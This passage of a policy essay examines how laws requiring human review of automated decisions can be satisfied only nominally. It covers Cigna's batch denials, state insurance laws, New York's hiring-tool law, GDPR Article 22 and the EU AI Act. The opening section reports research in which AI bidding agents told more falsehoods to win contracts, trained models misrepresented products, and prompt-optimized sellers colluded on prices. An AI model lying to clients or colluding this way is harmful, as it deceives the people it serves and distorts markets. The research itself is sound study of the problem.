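In other experiments, the agents changed through deliberate revision or training. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents bid for contracts. In one scenario, a client wanted an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needed 21 days and the other needed $6,500, so neither could honestly promise to meet both the deadline and the budget. An AI client chose between them based only on what they said, and nobody checked whether the winner delivered.

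Each agent then rewrote its own instructions once, after seeing its results. Among agents with no instruction about deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 percent. However, GPT-5 had already told at least one falsehood in 94 percent of sessions before the rewrite, so the agents didn't learn to lie from competition.

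The extra lies may not have won the contracts. Agents advised to stay honest also did well, and Gemini won every contest in one set of ten scenarios, although about 40 percent of its turns still contained falsehoods. The size of GPT-5's improvement is also uncertain. Before the rewrite, its two bidders won 6 and 4 percent of contests, which is odd because the client was supposed to pick one of them each time. A single rewrite with no population of rivals can't establish Ying and colleagues' claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy.

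El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Llama and Qwen, on messages that simulated audiences preferred. After training that also used the audience's comments, Llama's sales pitches beat those of its untrained version about 56 percent of the time, and the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91 to 1.27 percent with almost no gain in sales. On social media, Llama became more popular while its disinformation rate fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. Which traits change together seems to depend on the model, so a correlation that a regulator measures in one model may not hold in its successor.

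In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian 2026), an AI model repeatedly rewrote the advice it gave to two competing sellers. Their prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to the monopoly level, though total profit didn't change significantly. Because both sellers used the same advice, the result is evidence about the effects of a shared adviser and doesn't show which sellers would survive.

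### What a test of an oversight rule would need

The market in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment has no human overseers. Its agents all run on the same model and answer simple questions with one right answer. They don't trade or undercut one another and can't evade a charge, and the payment rule stays the same throughout. The researchers adjusted some settings in a pilot, including the number of rounds and the instruction for rewriting prompts. Their results show that a token charge can destroy accuracy, but not how often it would.

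A closer test would let simulated firms choose between open delegation, real review and nominal review, with some of the harm from errors falling on outsiders. Researchers could plant errors and count how many the reviewers corrected. They would also need to test detection rates above and below the threshold (c − e)/F and repeat the test with several models.

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) offers a partial template for studying evasion. It simulates markets of 80 firms over 240 periods and compares fixed rules, rules that adapt to observed harm, and partly random audits. The random audits don't raise the expected number of inspections, so a better result can't come simply from inspecting more.

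The experiment should apply the same rule to agents that know about it and agents that don't, which would help separate deliberate compliance from selection. *Institutional AI* (2026) tells the agents in its simulated market about their penalties. One agent learned that it was losing 100 percent of its profits and that two rounds without a violation would bring relief.

Researchers should also introduce the rule partway through, after delegation has had time to spread. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, trained small neural networks in two environments, in both orders. One environment rewarded only finishing the task, and the other sometimes rewarded obeying a rule of conduct instead. When the task-only environment came first, a network that retrained on its whole history still broke the rule about 10 percent of the time after a second phase ten times as long as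 the first. A network that trained only on its latest experience fell below that rate within about 30 steps.

Firms with settled routines may be more like the network with the long memory. If so, a review requirement that works well from the first round could work much more slowly in an industry that has already dismissed its reviewers.

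## Doctors who must sign insurance denials

American health insurance shows how mandated review works in practice. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it for medical reasons, and insurers have had years to find ways around the requirement.

### How an insurer turns down a claim

Insurers judge treatments at two main points, as KFF, a health policy organization, explains in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). In prior authorization, the insurer decides before treatment whether the plan will cover it. In claims review, it decides afterwards whether to pay and how much. Some denials are administrative, for instance because the plan excludes a service. Others depend on medical necessity, meaning whether the particular patient needed the treatment. State rules leave that judgment to a doctor because it takes clinical knowledge.

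ProPublica described the usual procedure in a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum. A nurse screens the claim, and then a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, should examine the patient's records and the coverage policy before deciding. Former executives said processing a denial can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used to pay claims for many cheap tests without reviewing them, because a review would have cost more than the test. The requirement to use a doctor protected patients with small claims mainly by making those claims unprofitable to deny.

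### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna found a way to refuse small claims cheaply. In 2010 it brought in Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, to look for savings, and his team listed the diagnoses for which the company would accept each test or procedure. Cigna called the list PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and doctors signed the denials in batches. According to former employees, the doctors saw no patient records, and one said it took only 10 seconds to sign 50 denials.

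Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 in a single month. The denials took about 100 hours in total, but at five minutes each they would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

PxDx was a tool that looked up matches in a list, not a modern AI model. But the mandate concerns what the doctor does, and a doctor who signs whatever such software flags is an overseer in name only.

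A 2014 company presentation shows why the speed mattered. Before Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list, it expected the change to let it refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. If a proper review had cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the savings.

Muney told ProPublica that PxDx had saved billions of dollars, and that his team had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare. Insurance executives said similar systems existed throughout the industry, which fits Alchian's picture of firms copying what seems to work for others. UnitedHealthcare said its technology complied with the law but didn't directly say whether it had such a system.

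Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5 percent would. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed Cigna's denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a later statement in which the company said that patients don't lose care, because the review comes after treatment, and that most face no extra costs even when it denies a claim. Cigna also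 said that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm" and resembles reviews that the federal Medicare agency has used for years. ProPublica reported that Medicare and Medicaid automatically block wrongly coded claims, but don't reject claims on medical grounds that way.

### The case in court

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plans required a medical director to decide questions of medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors operated the software. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument on March 31, 2025, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. It found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. The patients could therefore pursue their claim that Cigna had breached its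 fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in plan members' interests.

At that stage the judge had to take the patients' account of PxDx largely as true, so the ruling settles how to read the promise but not what Cigna's doctors did. An insurer could escape this part of the ruling by removing the promise from its plans, but it would still face state law. The court let a second claim proceed under a California rule that only a competent licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. According to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025), the court said that federal law does not expressly override that rule.

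Cigna won on other points. The court dismissed every claim for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients also lost their claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial and that these three had received none, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. Patients rarely know how an insurer reached its decision, so their lawsuits are an unreliable way to detect nominal review.

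Cigna denied in its answer to the complaint (2025) that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case can cover a whole class of patients, and the existing schedule set trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

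A trial on that date would come more than five years after the denials ProPublica counted. PxDx had been running for about a decade before former employees and leaked documents exposed it. In the three-type model, the chance p that a nominal overseer pays a fine in any year must have been very small.

### What newer laws ask of the reviewer

California already allowed only licensed professionals to issue these denials when Cigna's doctors were signing them in batches. A new law that repeats this requirement adds little unless it also specifies what the professional must do or requires records that show whether they did it.

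*Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026) summarizes the laws states passed in 2024 and 2025. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) covers the next round of state laws, and *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) adds some details. Two bills in Congress would go further than most of the state laws.

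| Law or bill | What the reviewer must do | Records or inspection |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 (in force January 2025) | Make the final decision | State agencies can inspect the AI tool |
| Washington SB 5395 (June 2026) | Make the decision to deny | Number of prior authorizations denied with AI's help |
| Maryland HB 1563 (June 2026) | Adds no new duty | Quarterly counts of denials, with the type of service and any use of AI or other software |
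| Arizona HB 2175 (July 2026) | Review each denial individually, using independent medical judgment | None in its review clause; separate rules require the responsible doctor's name |
| Indiana HB 1271 (July 2026) | Review the medical record before the insurer downcodes a claim on AI's advice | None listed |
| Georgia's 2026 law (January 2027) | Review and approve the denial | None listed |
| Utah SB 319 (January 2027) | Use independent medical judgment | Public approval and denial statistics |
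| Doctors Not AI Act (federal bill) | Use independent clinical judgment | Patients receive the AI-generated information |
| Protecting Patients from Automated Denials Act (federal bill) | Sign a statement that they used independent judgment | Long-term records, regular reports and federal audits |

Georgia's requirement comes closest to a bare signature. Arizona's is stricter. The Arizona Legislature wrote that the medical director "shall individually review the denial" and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, which seems to rule out signing in batches. But a doctor who glances at claims one at a time can still say that each decision was independent. An earlier version would have banned using AI for such denials altogether, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. Since September 2025, Arizona has not required the medical director to sign a written denial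 of prior authorization by hand, though insurers must keep a record of who was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. That record identifies a doctor to question but does not show how the doctor reached the decision.

Indiana's law may be the easiest to test because it requires a professional to review the patient's medical record, and an insurer's computer system can log whether anyone opened the file. Cigna's doctors reportedly never opened patients' files. Indiana's law covers only downcoding, or paying for a cheaper service than the one the provider billed.

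Several of these laws would not cover PxDx. Washington's law applies to prior authorization, as Silverboard and colleagues describe it, while PxDx dealt with treatment that patients had already received. Many insurers voluntarily pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials of prior authorization, and that pledge would not cover PxDx either. California's and Arizona's laws apply both before and after treatment.

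Insurers could also avoid these rules by not classifying their software as AI. Washington counts denials made with the help of AI, so an insurer that considers its software a simple matching tool could report none. Cigna's chief executive told Congress in early 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial". Maryland's wording is harder to avoid because it also covers other software tools.

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News in early 2026 that most of the state legislation he has seen requires a human to sign off on an AI's decision without specifying what that means (*Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*). The laws don't make clear how much review is enough, and he expects people to become a little lazy over time and approve whatever the computer suggests. Phrases such as "independent medical judgment" only partly address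 this problem, because they describe a state of mind that an inspector can't observe.

The Doctors Not AI Act uses similar language. Four House members from both parties introduced it on September 1, 2026. The Office of Rep. Tom Barrett says in *Barrett Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Protect Patients From AI Insurance Denials* (2026) that the bill would require a licensed professional "exercising independent clinical judgment" to make any finding that care isn't necessary. Barrett's office explains elsewhere that it would also give patients the AI-generated information behind a decision. Patients could then check whether the doctor's reasons merely repeat the software's, though few probably will if only one in twenty appeals a denial.

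The other bill applies to Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans. According to *Conaway and Murphy Introduce Bill to Protect Patients from AI-Assisted Insurance Denials* (Office of Rep. Herb Conaway, 2026), physicians would have to attest that AI neither generated nor dictated the denial. Patients would also learn the reviewing physician's identification number, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the *Protecting Patients from Automated Denials Act*. Signing a false statement is riskier for a doctor than carelessly clicking through a denial, so the bill might discourage nominal review even if audits were rare. But a doctor could still sign thousands of attestations as quickly as the denials themselves.

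### Plans that state law cannot reach

Many employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), exempts these self-insured plans from most state insurance rules. According to KFF, most workers with employer coverage belong to one. So even a strict state review requirement can't protect most workers with employer coverage, and an insurer could keep careful reviewers for state-regulated plans and deny claims in bulk for the rest. Congress may also override some state laws.

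ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but federal regulators haven't explained what that means when software does the reviewing. In at least one similar case, the Labor Department accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without judging medical necessity in each one. The case ended in a settlement that included a fund to compensate patients. Since 2024, federal rules for Medicare Advantage have also required a health professional to review denials made on medical grounds, and Medicaid has its own contract terms.

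### Why better AI makes careful checking more expensive

Even an employer that wants real review may struggle to pay for it. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon called this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. As an AI system becomes more reliable, a reviewer is less likely to find anything wrong, so the employer must pay more to make careful checking worth the reviewer's effort.

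Suppose a reviewer needs $2 to make up for the effort of checking a case properly, and a proper check always reveals any error. The employer can't observe the effort, so it pays a bonus for every correct final decision. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, checking raises the reviewer's chance of the bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. With an error rate of 1 percent, it must be at least $200, and with 0.1 percent, $2,000. The employer also has to pay it on nearly every case, because nearly every decision is correct whether or not anyone checked.

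Yin, Su and Li (2026) extend this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If p is now the AI's error rate, the payment needed under any simple bonus of this kind grows at least as fast as 1/p. They also prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids the problem entirely. But for more complicated rules, the minimum they establish grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, so the necessary payment might rise much more slowly. When the error rate falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, 1/p rises a hundredfold while its logarithm only triples.

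Both results assume that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that an employer can't make them pay for mistakes out of their own pockets. Doctors may also care about their patients or their licenses, but Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns that professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when AI rarely fails. It says firms may respond by delaying advanced AI, relying on it completely and accepting the failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

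*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that even motivated reviewers can handle only so many cases, and that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors. If AI tripled the number of applications to an agency while better screening halved its error rate, harmful approvals would still rise by 50%.

In the three-type model, the paradox raises c, the cost of real oversight. If c rose from 6 to 11 points and the other numbers stayed the same, inspectors would have to catch 20 percent of nominal overseers a year instead of 10. A mandate that works when a legislature passes it could fail a few years later simply because the AI has improved.

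Insurance is a harder case because the employer Bastani and Cachon describe wants to find errors, while an insurer that wrongly refuses a $350 test keeps the money unless the patient appeals. If 5 percent of patients appeal and all of them win, the insurer repays an average of $17.50 per wrongful denial. Without a regulator, it has little financial reason to pay for careful review, however accurate the AI is.

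### How to detect a doctor who only signs

The easiest measure to collect is time per case. Cigna already sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared PxDx cases, so a regulator could request such data without creating much new work. An average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that nobody read the files. A longer time is much weaker evidence that someone did, because a doctor can leave a file open while doing something else, or the insurer can program a delay before the doctor can sign. A strict minimum would also waste honest doctors' time on simple cases.

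Reversal rates are harder to interpret, because careful doctors also rarely overrule good software. An insurer that needed some reversals on record could have the software flag a few obviously valid claims for denial, expecting the doctors to approve them. Regulators could instead look at how often outside reviewers overturn the doctors' decisions, which the insurer doesn't control directly. But few patients appeal, those who do aren't typical, and an insurer could keep the rate down by paying the claims with the strongest appeals before they reach an outside reviewer.

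To test whether reviewers are checking the AI's answers, Yin and colleagues propose that an employer plant wrong answers in a small share of cases and pay a bonus to reviewers who correct them. In the $2 example, planting errors in 5 percent of cases and paying $40 for each one caught makes checking worthwhile at an average cost of $2 a case, however accurate the AI becomes. Yin and colleagues tried the scheme on survey and protein data and found large savings, but they assumed how reviewers would respond to the bonus instead of observing real reviewers.

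A regulator could use the same method to enforce a mandate. It would slip valid claims into the batch the software had marked for denial, count how many of the valid claims the doctors denied, and remove them before anyone received a letter. Ten test claims might be enough to expose a doctor who reads nothing. A careful doctor who catches 80 percent of planted errors would miss all ten only about once in ten million times, so the method avoids much of the risk of fining doctors who do review the claims.

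Insurers would try to recognize the test cases. An invented patient with no medical history would stand out, and an insurer could send any suspicious claim to its most careful doctor. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's own past mistakes, which a reviewer could hardly identify without checking the answer. In insurance, claims that outside reviewers have approved on appeal would work well, such as Van Terheyden's blood test with his name and other identifying details changed. The regulator would have to choose and insert the cases itself, because an insurer running its own test could warn its doctors.

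None of the state laws, as Silverboard and colleagues describe them, requires planted errors or a log of the time doctors spend. There is also little evidence about the laws' effects. Becker's and Silverboard and colleagues both explain what insurers must do, but neither gives figures on denials before and after the laws took effect. Maryland's and Washington's reporting rules took effect only in June 2026, and Utah's law doesn't start until January 2027. California's law has been in force for almost two years, so it is the best place to look for an effect. But inspecting an AI tool there won't show whether a doctor read the file.

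The new counts will be hard to interpret. A fall in denials could mean that doctors are approving more of the claims the software flags, or that the software is flagging fewer. Most insurers may also report no AI denials. In a 2025 survey that the Kansas Legislative Research Department cites, 68 percent of companies selling individual major medical insurance were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, but only 12 percent were using or exploring it to deny them.

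## Laws that apply only when no human decides

The state insurance laws require a doctor to take part in a denial. Other laws let a firm automate a decision completely but impose extra duties if it does, such as getting an audit, giving notice or letting people ask for a human. A firm can avoid those duties by having an employee make the decision or, much more cheaply, by claiming that one already does. Whether such a law helps firms with real oversight therefore depends heavily on its trigger, the condition that brings a firm under it.

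### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Each year an independent auditor must test the tool for bias by comparing how often it favors people of different sexes and races. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Employers may keep using a tool that does badly in the audit and don't have to offer candidates a human alternative.

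The law applies only if the employer uses the tool's score, ranking or recommendation "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined that phrase in a rule that took effect on July 5, 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The employer must do at least one of three things:

- rely on the tool's output alone
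- give the output more weight than any other criterion
- use the output to overrule a conclusion from other factors, including a person's judgment

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by giving 30 percent of the weight to an AI score and 35 percent each to experience and qualifications. The law doesn't apply, because the AI score has the least weight. But if nearly all the applicants have the same degree and similar experience, the AI score decides who gets an interview. Read literally, the law also exempts an employer that averages three equally weighted AI scores with no human involved, because no score outweighs the others. However, a court might well treat the three as a single tool.

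An employer can avoid the law this way by adopting a hiring policy with suitable weights. It doesn't need a reviewer or even a signature, so e, the cost of pretending in the three-type model, is close to zero.

Even if every employer were honest, the law would make human screening cheaper than automation only for small employers. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 a year, and a recruiter who earns $30 an hour reads an application in five minutes. An employer that receives 1,000 applications a year would save money by dropping the tool, because reading them all costs $2,500. With 100,000 applications, reading would cost $250,000, so a large employer would rather pay for the audit. Employers that use the same tool may also share an audit if they contribute their own data, which makes automation even cheaper.

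### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In the fall of 2023, Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were complying (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They asked 155 Cornell students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 employers with a posted audit and 13 with a posted notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent to applicants later.

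These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law. Some employers where the students found no audit were breaking it and others weren't, and the students couldn't tell which from the websites. An employer might not use a hiring tool, or might use one without having heard of the law. It might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law didn't cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit it was keeping private. It might also have posted the documents somewhere the students didn't look.

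If only 14 of the 267 employers used a tool that the law covers, all of them may have posted their audits, but if 140 used one, at most one in ten posted an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or falls outside it. Whether the law applies depends on how much weight the employer gives to the tool's output, which only the employer knows.

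The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. They may be right, because the rule's definition is narrow, but nobody outside those firms can check. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't really covered. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Supporters of human hiring would hope for this response, but it comes from a single firm.

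Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Publishing one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and losing a discrimination case could cost much more than the city's fine. The audits report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall short of that standard, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it.

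The pattern continued after the law's first few months. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits published by early November 2024. The audits covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that over 98 percent of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so we can't tell from the gap how many companies were breaking it.

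### What the city's inspectors looked at

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

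All 32 companies had published audits, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of a consultancy that sells help with such audits. The city had taken the names from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. So an employer was much less likely to be inspected if it published no audit than if it published a flawed one.

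Complaints from applicants did little to fill the gap. When state auditors phoned the city's hotline to test it, 75 percent of their calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants would have trouble complaining even if the hotline worked, because they rarely know whether an AI score outweighed everything else in their application.

Sources disagree about whether the department could have investigated without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no such power. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the department could look for violations but rarely did. The department replied that its resources were limited and that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But employers that stay silent leave no public record, so there would be little such evidence even if violations were common. The department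 agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations other than through complaints.

The city may now be changing its approach. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Daily violations can cost an employer about $547,500 a year, so even a modest chance of detection might exceed the threshold in the three-type model, although the city would first have to prove that the law applied.

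For that, inspectors would need the tool's rankings and a record of who advanced. If recruiters interviewed exactly the 50 applicants with the highest AI scores out of 1,000, a policy that gives the score 30 percent of the weight is a poor description of how they chose. The department has promised to use interviews and hiring-tool demonstrations. A demonstration would show how a tool ranks people but not what recruiters do with the ranking.

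### Europe's rule on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about individuals that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or other significant effects on them (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The maximum fine is 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

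Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a firm can't avoid it by adding a token reviewer, according to guidelines that European data protection regulators endorsed in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the computer's result without influencing it, the decision is still solely automated. Cigna's 1.2-second reviews would presumably fail this test.

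In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic. The drivers had to sue to establish this, and few people who are fired or refused a loan by an algorithm will do the same.

Human review can fail even when reviewers try to do the job properly. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports experiments in which AI systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time. When the answers later turned out wrong, people who had come to rely on them were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola also cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who argue that for this reason the legal line between automated and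 human decisions is too simple. Regulators that check only whether reviewers are qualified would miss those who have the authority, training and time to do the job but still change nothing.

### When the score is the decision

The EU Court of Justice considered the effect of a computer's output in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other firms. A loan applicant asked SCHUFA for information about their score after a lender turned them down. SCHUFA refused to explain in detail how it had weighted the data, and argued that it only supplied information to the firms that made the decisions.

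The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It noted that banks refuse loans to consumers with low scores "in almost all cases", according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. If only the lending decision had counted, the agency would have escaped Article 22, and the bank couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

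Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the ruling extends Article 22 to firms that only produce scores. The Court also read the Article as a prohibition in principle, so a firm can break it even if nobody objects to the decision. Unlike New York's hiring rule, Article 22, as the Court reads it, doesn't let a scoring agency escape simply by pointing to a human at the lender.

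Verfassungsblog notes that the Court relied on the referring German court's description of how banks use SCHUFA's scores. The Court didn't measure this itself. In a dispute about a different score, someone would have to find out how strongly the lender relies on it. Counting refusals isn't enough to show this, because a careful loan officer may also refuse most people with low scores after looking at their income and debts.

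An inspector can learn more about whether a score decides the outcome by looking at applicants close to the cutoff. Suppose a bank approves 90 percent of applicants who score 600 to 604 and 10 percent of those who score 595 to 599. The two groups should be almost identical otherwise, so the score is probably deciding who gets approved. If the approval rate instead falls from 52 to 48 percent, the cutoff has little effect. The inspector would need only the scores and outcomes for this test, not the bank's account of its procedures.

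Lenders could still make the test harder to apply. A bank could buy scores from three agencies so that no single score seems to decide, or replace a sharp cutoff with a formula that gradually lowers the chance of approval. Agencies might also ask lenders to certify that they don't rely strongly on the score. Unless regulators also checked the lending records, that would bring back the problem in New York, where the legal result depends on what firms say about themselves.

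### Changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a firm could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would make it easier to automate lending openly, so lenders would have less reason to keep a reviewer or pretend to have one.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the country's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a firm can't avoid the rules by adding a token reviewer. But the Act also loosened the rules by allowing most automated decisions that don't use sensitive data, such as health records, as long as the firm informs people and lets them contest the result.

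### The EU AI Act and its exemption for minor tasks

The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that normally count as high-risk, including hiring and credit assessment, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Another article requires the firm that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

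These duties come close to real oversight, but Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to review every decision or spend a minimum amount of time on each one. A hiring system might satisfy the design requirement even if the recruiter who can override its rankings never does. Inspectors would have to look at how the firm uses the system to find out whether anyone exercises that authority.

Developers can avoid the high-risk duties through Article 6(3). It exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also do one of the following:

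- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing a human assessment
- carry out a task that prepares for an assessment

A tool that translates job applications for a recruiter would probably qualify as preparatory. A tool that summarizes each application in a paragraph is a more doubtful case. Its developer could call the summary preparatory because a recruiter makes the choice. But a recruiter with 500 applications may read only the summaries, and an applicant whose main achievement is left out has little chance.

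The developer first judges whether its system qualifies and must document that assessment. Regulators can request the assessment, test the system and fine a developer that misclassified it to avoid the rules. So far this resembles New York's approach, except that the developer must write down its reasoning and regulators can obtain it.

However, the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance or financial situation. Tools that rank applicants or calculate credit scores almost certainly do this. Their developers can't remove them from the high-risk category by promising that a human will make the final choice, or by asking customers to give the score less weight.

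None of these duties yet applies to hiring or credit. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for listed uses will start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, the National Law Review reports. The duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, will start on August 2, 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. So there is no enforcement record to show whether developers will overuse the exemption.

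### Which triggers a firm can talk its way out of

| Law | What brings a firm or system under it | Evidence an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer gives a tool's output more weight than any other criterion, relies on it alone or lets it overrule people | The tool's rankings and a record of who advanced |
| GDPR Article 22, where a firm uses its own system | No human has meaningful influence on the decision | Time spent, files opened and errors corrected |
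| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | A lender relies strongly on another firm's score | Scores and outcomes, especially near a cutoff |
| AI Act Article 6(3) | The system serves a listed purpose and doesn't qualify as a minor task | What the system produces and whether it profiles people |

Whether Local Law 144 applies depends most on how a firm describes its own process, while the SCHUFA ruling depends most on the observable effect of a score. The AI Act relies on the developer's own assessment for minor tasks, but for profiling it depends on what the system does.

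Wright and colleagues recommend basing coverage on a system's purpose. A hiring law would then apply to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. That would largely solve the problem of null compliance, because coverage would depend on whether the employer has such a system.

Applying the charge to firms both with and without human reviewers would also remove the reward for human oversight. In the three-type model, real review costs 6 points and the charge costs 8, so a firm with reviewers would pay 14 points and one without them 8. Such a law might reduce bias, but firms that delegate would keep their full 6-point advantage.

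The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, not on whether a human makes the decision. A firm therefore can't lawfully save money by leaving the overseers out. Regulators will have to tell real overseers from nominal ones.

A trigger based on effects could still reward firms where humans decide, if regulators measured the effects carefully. An employer would avoid the extra duties if its recruiters often departed from the AI ranking and could explain why, but not if they always followed it. But careful recruiters will seldom depart from a very good ranking, so inspectors would need to test them with planted errors, as in insurance.

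## The AI Layoff Trap: a model of an automation tax

A firm could owe an automation tax whenever AI does a task that a worker used to do, even if a person signs the result. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) use a mathematical model in *The AI Layoff Trap* to argue for such a tax. Their concern is lost business rather than keeping people in charge. Laid-off workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its staff with AI takes business away from other firms.

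### What one firm saves and the others lose

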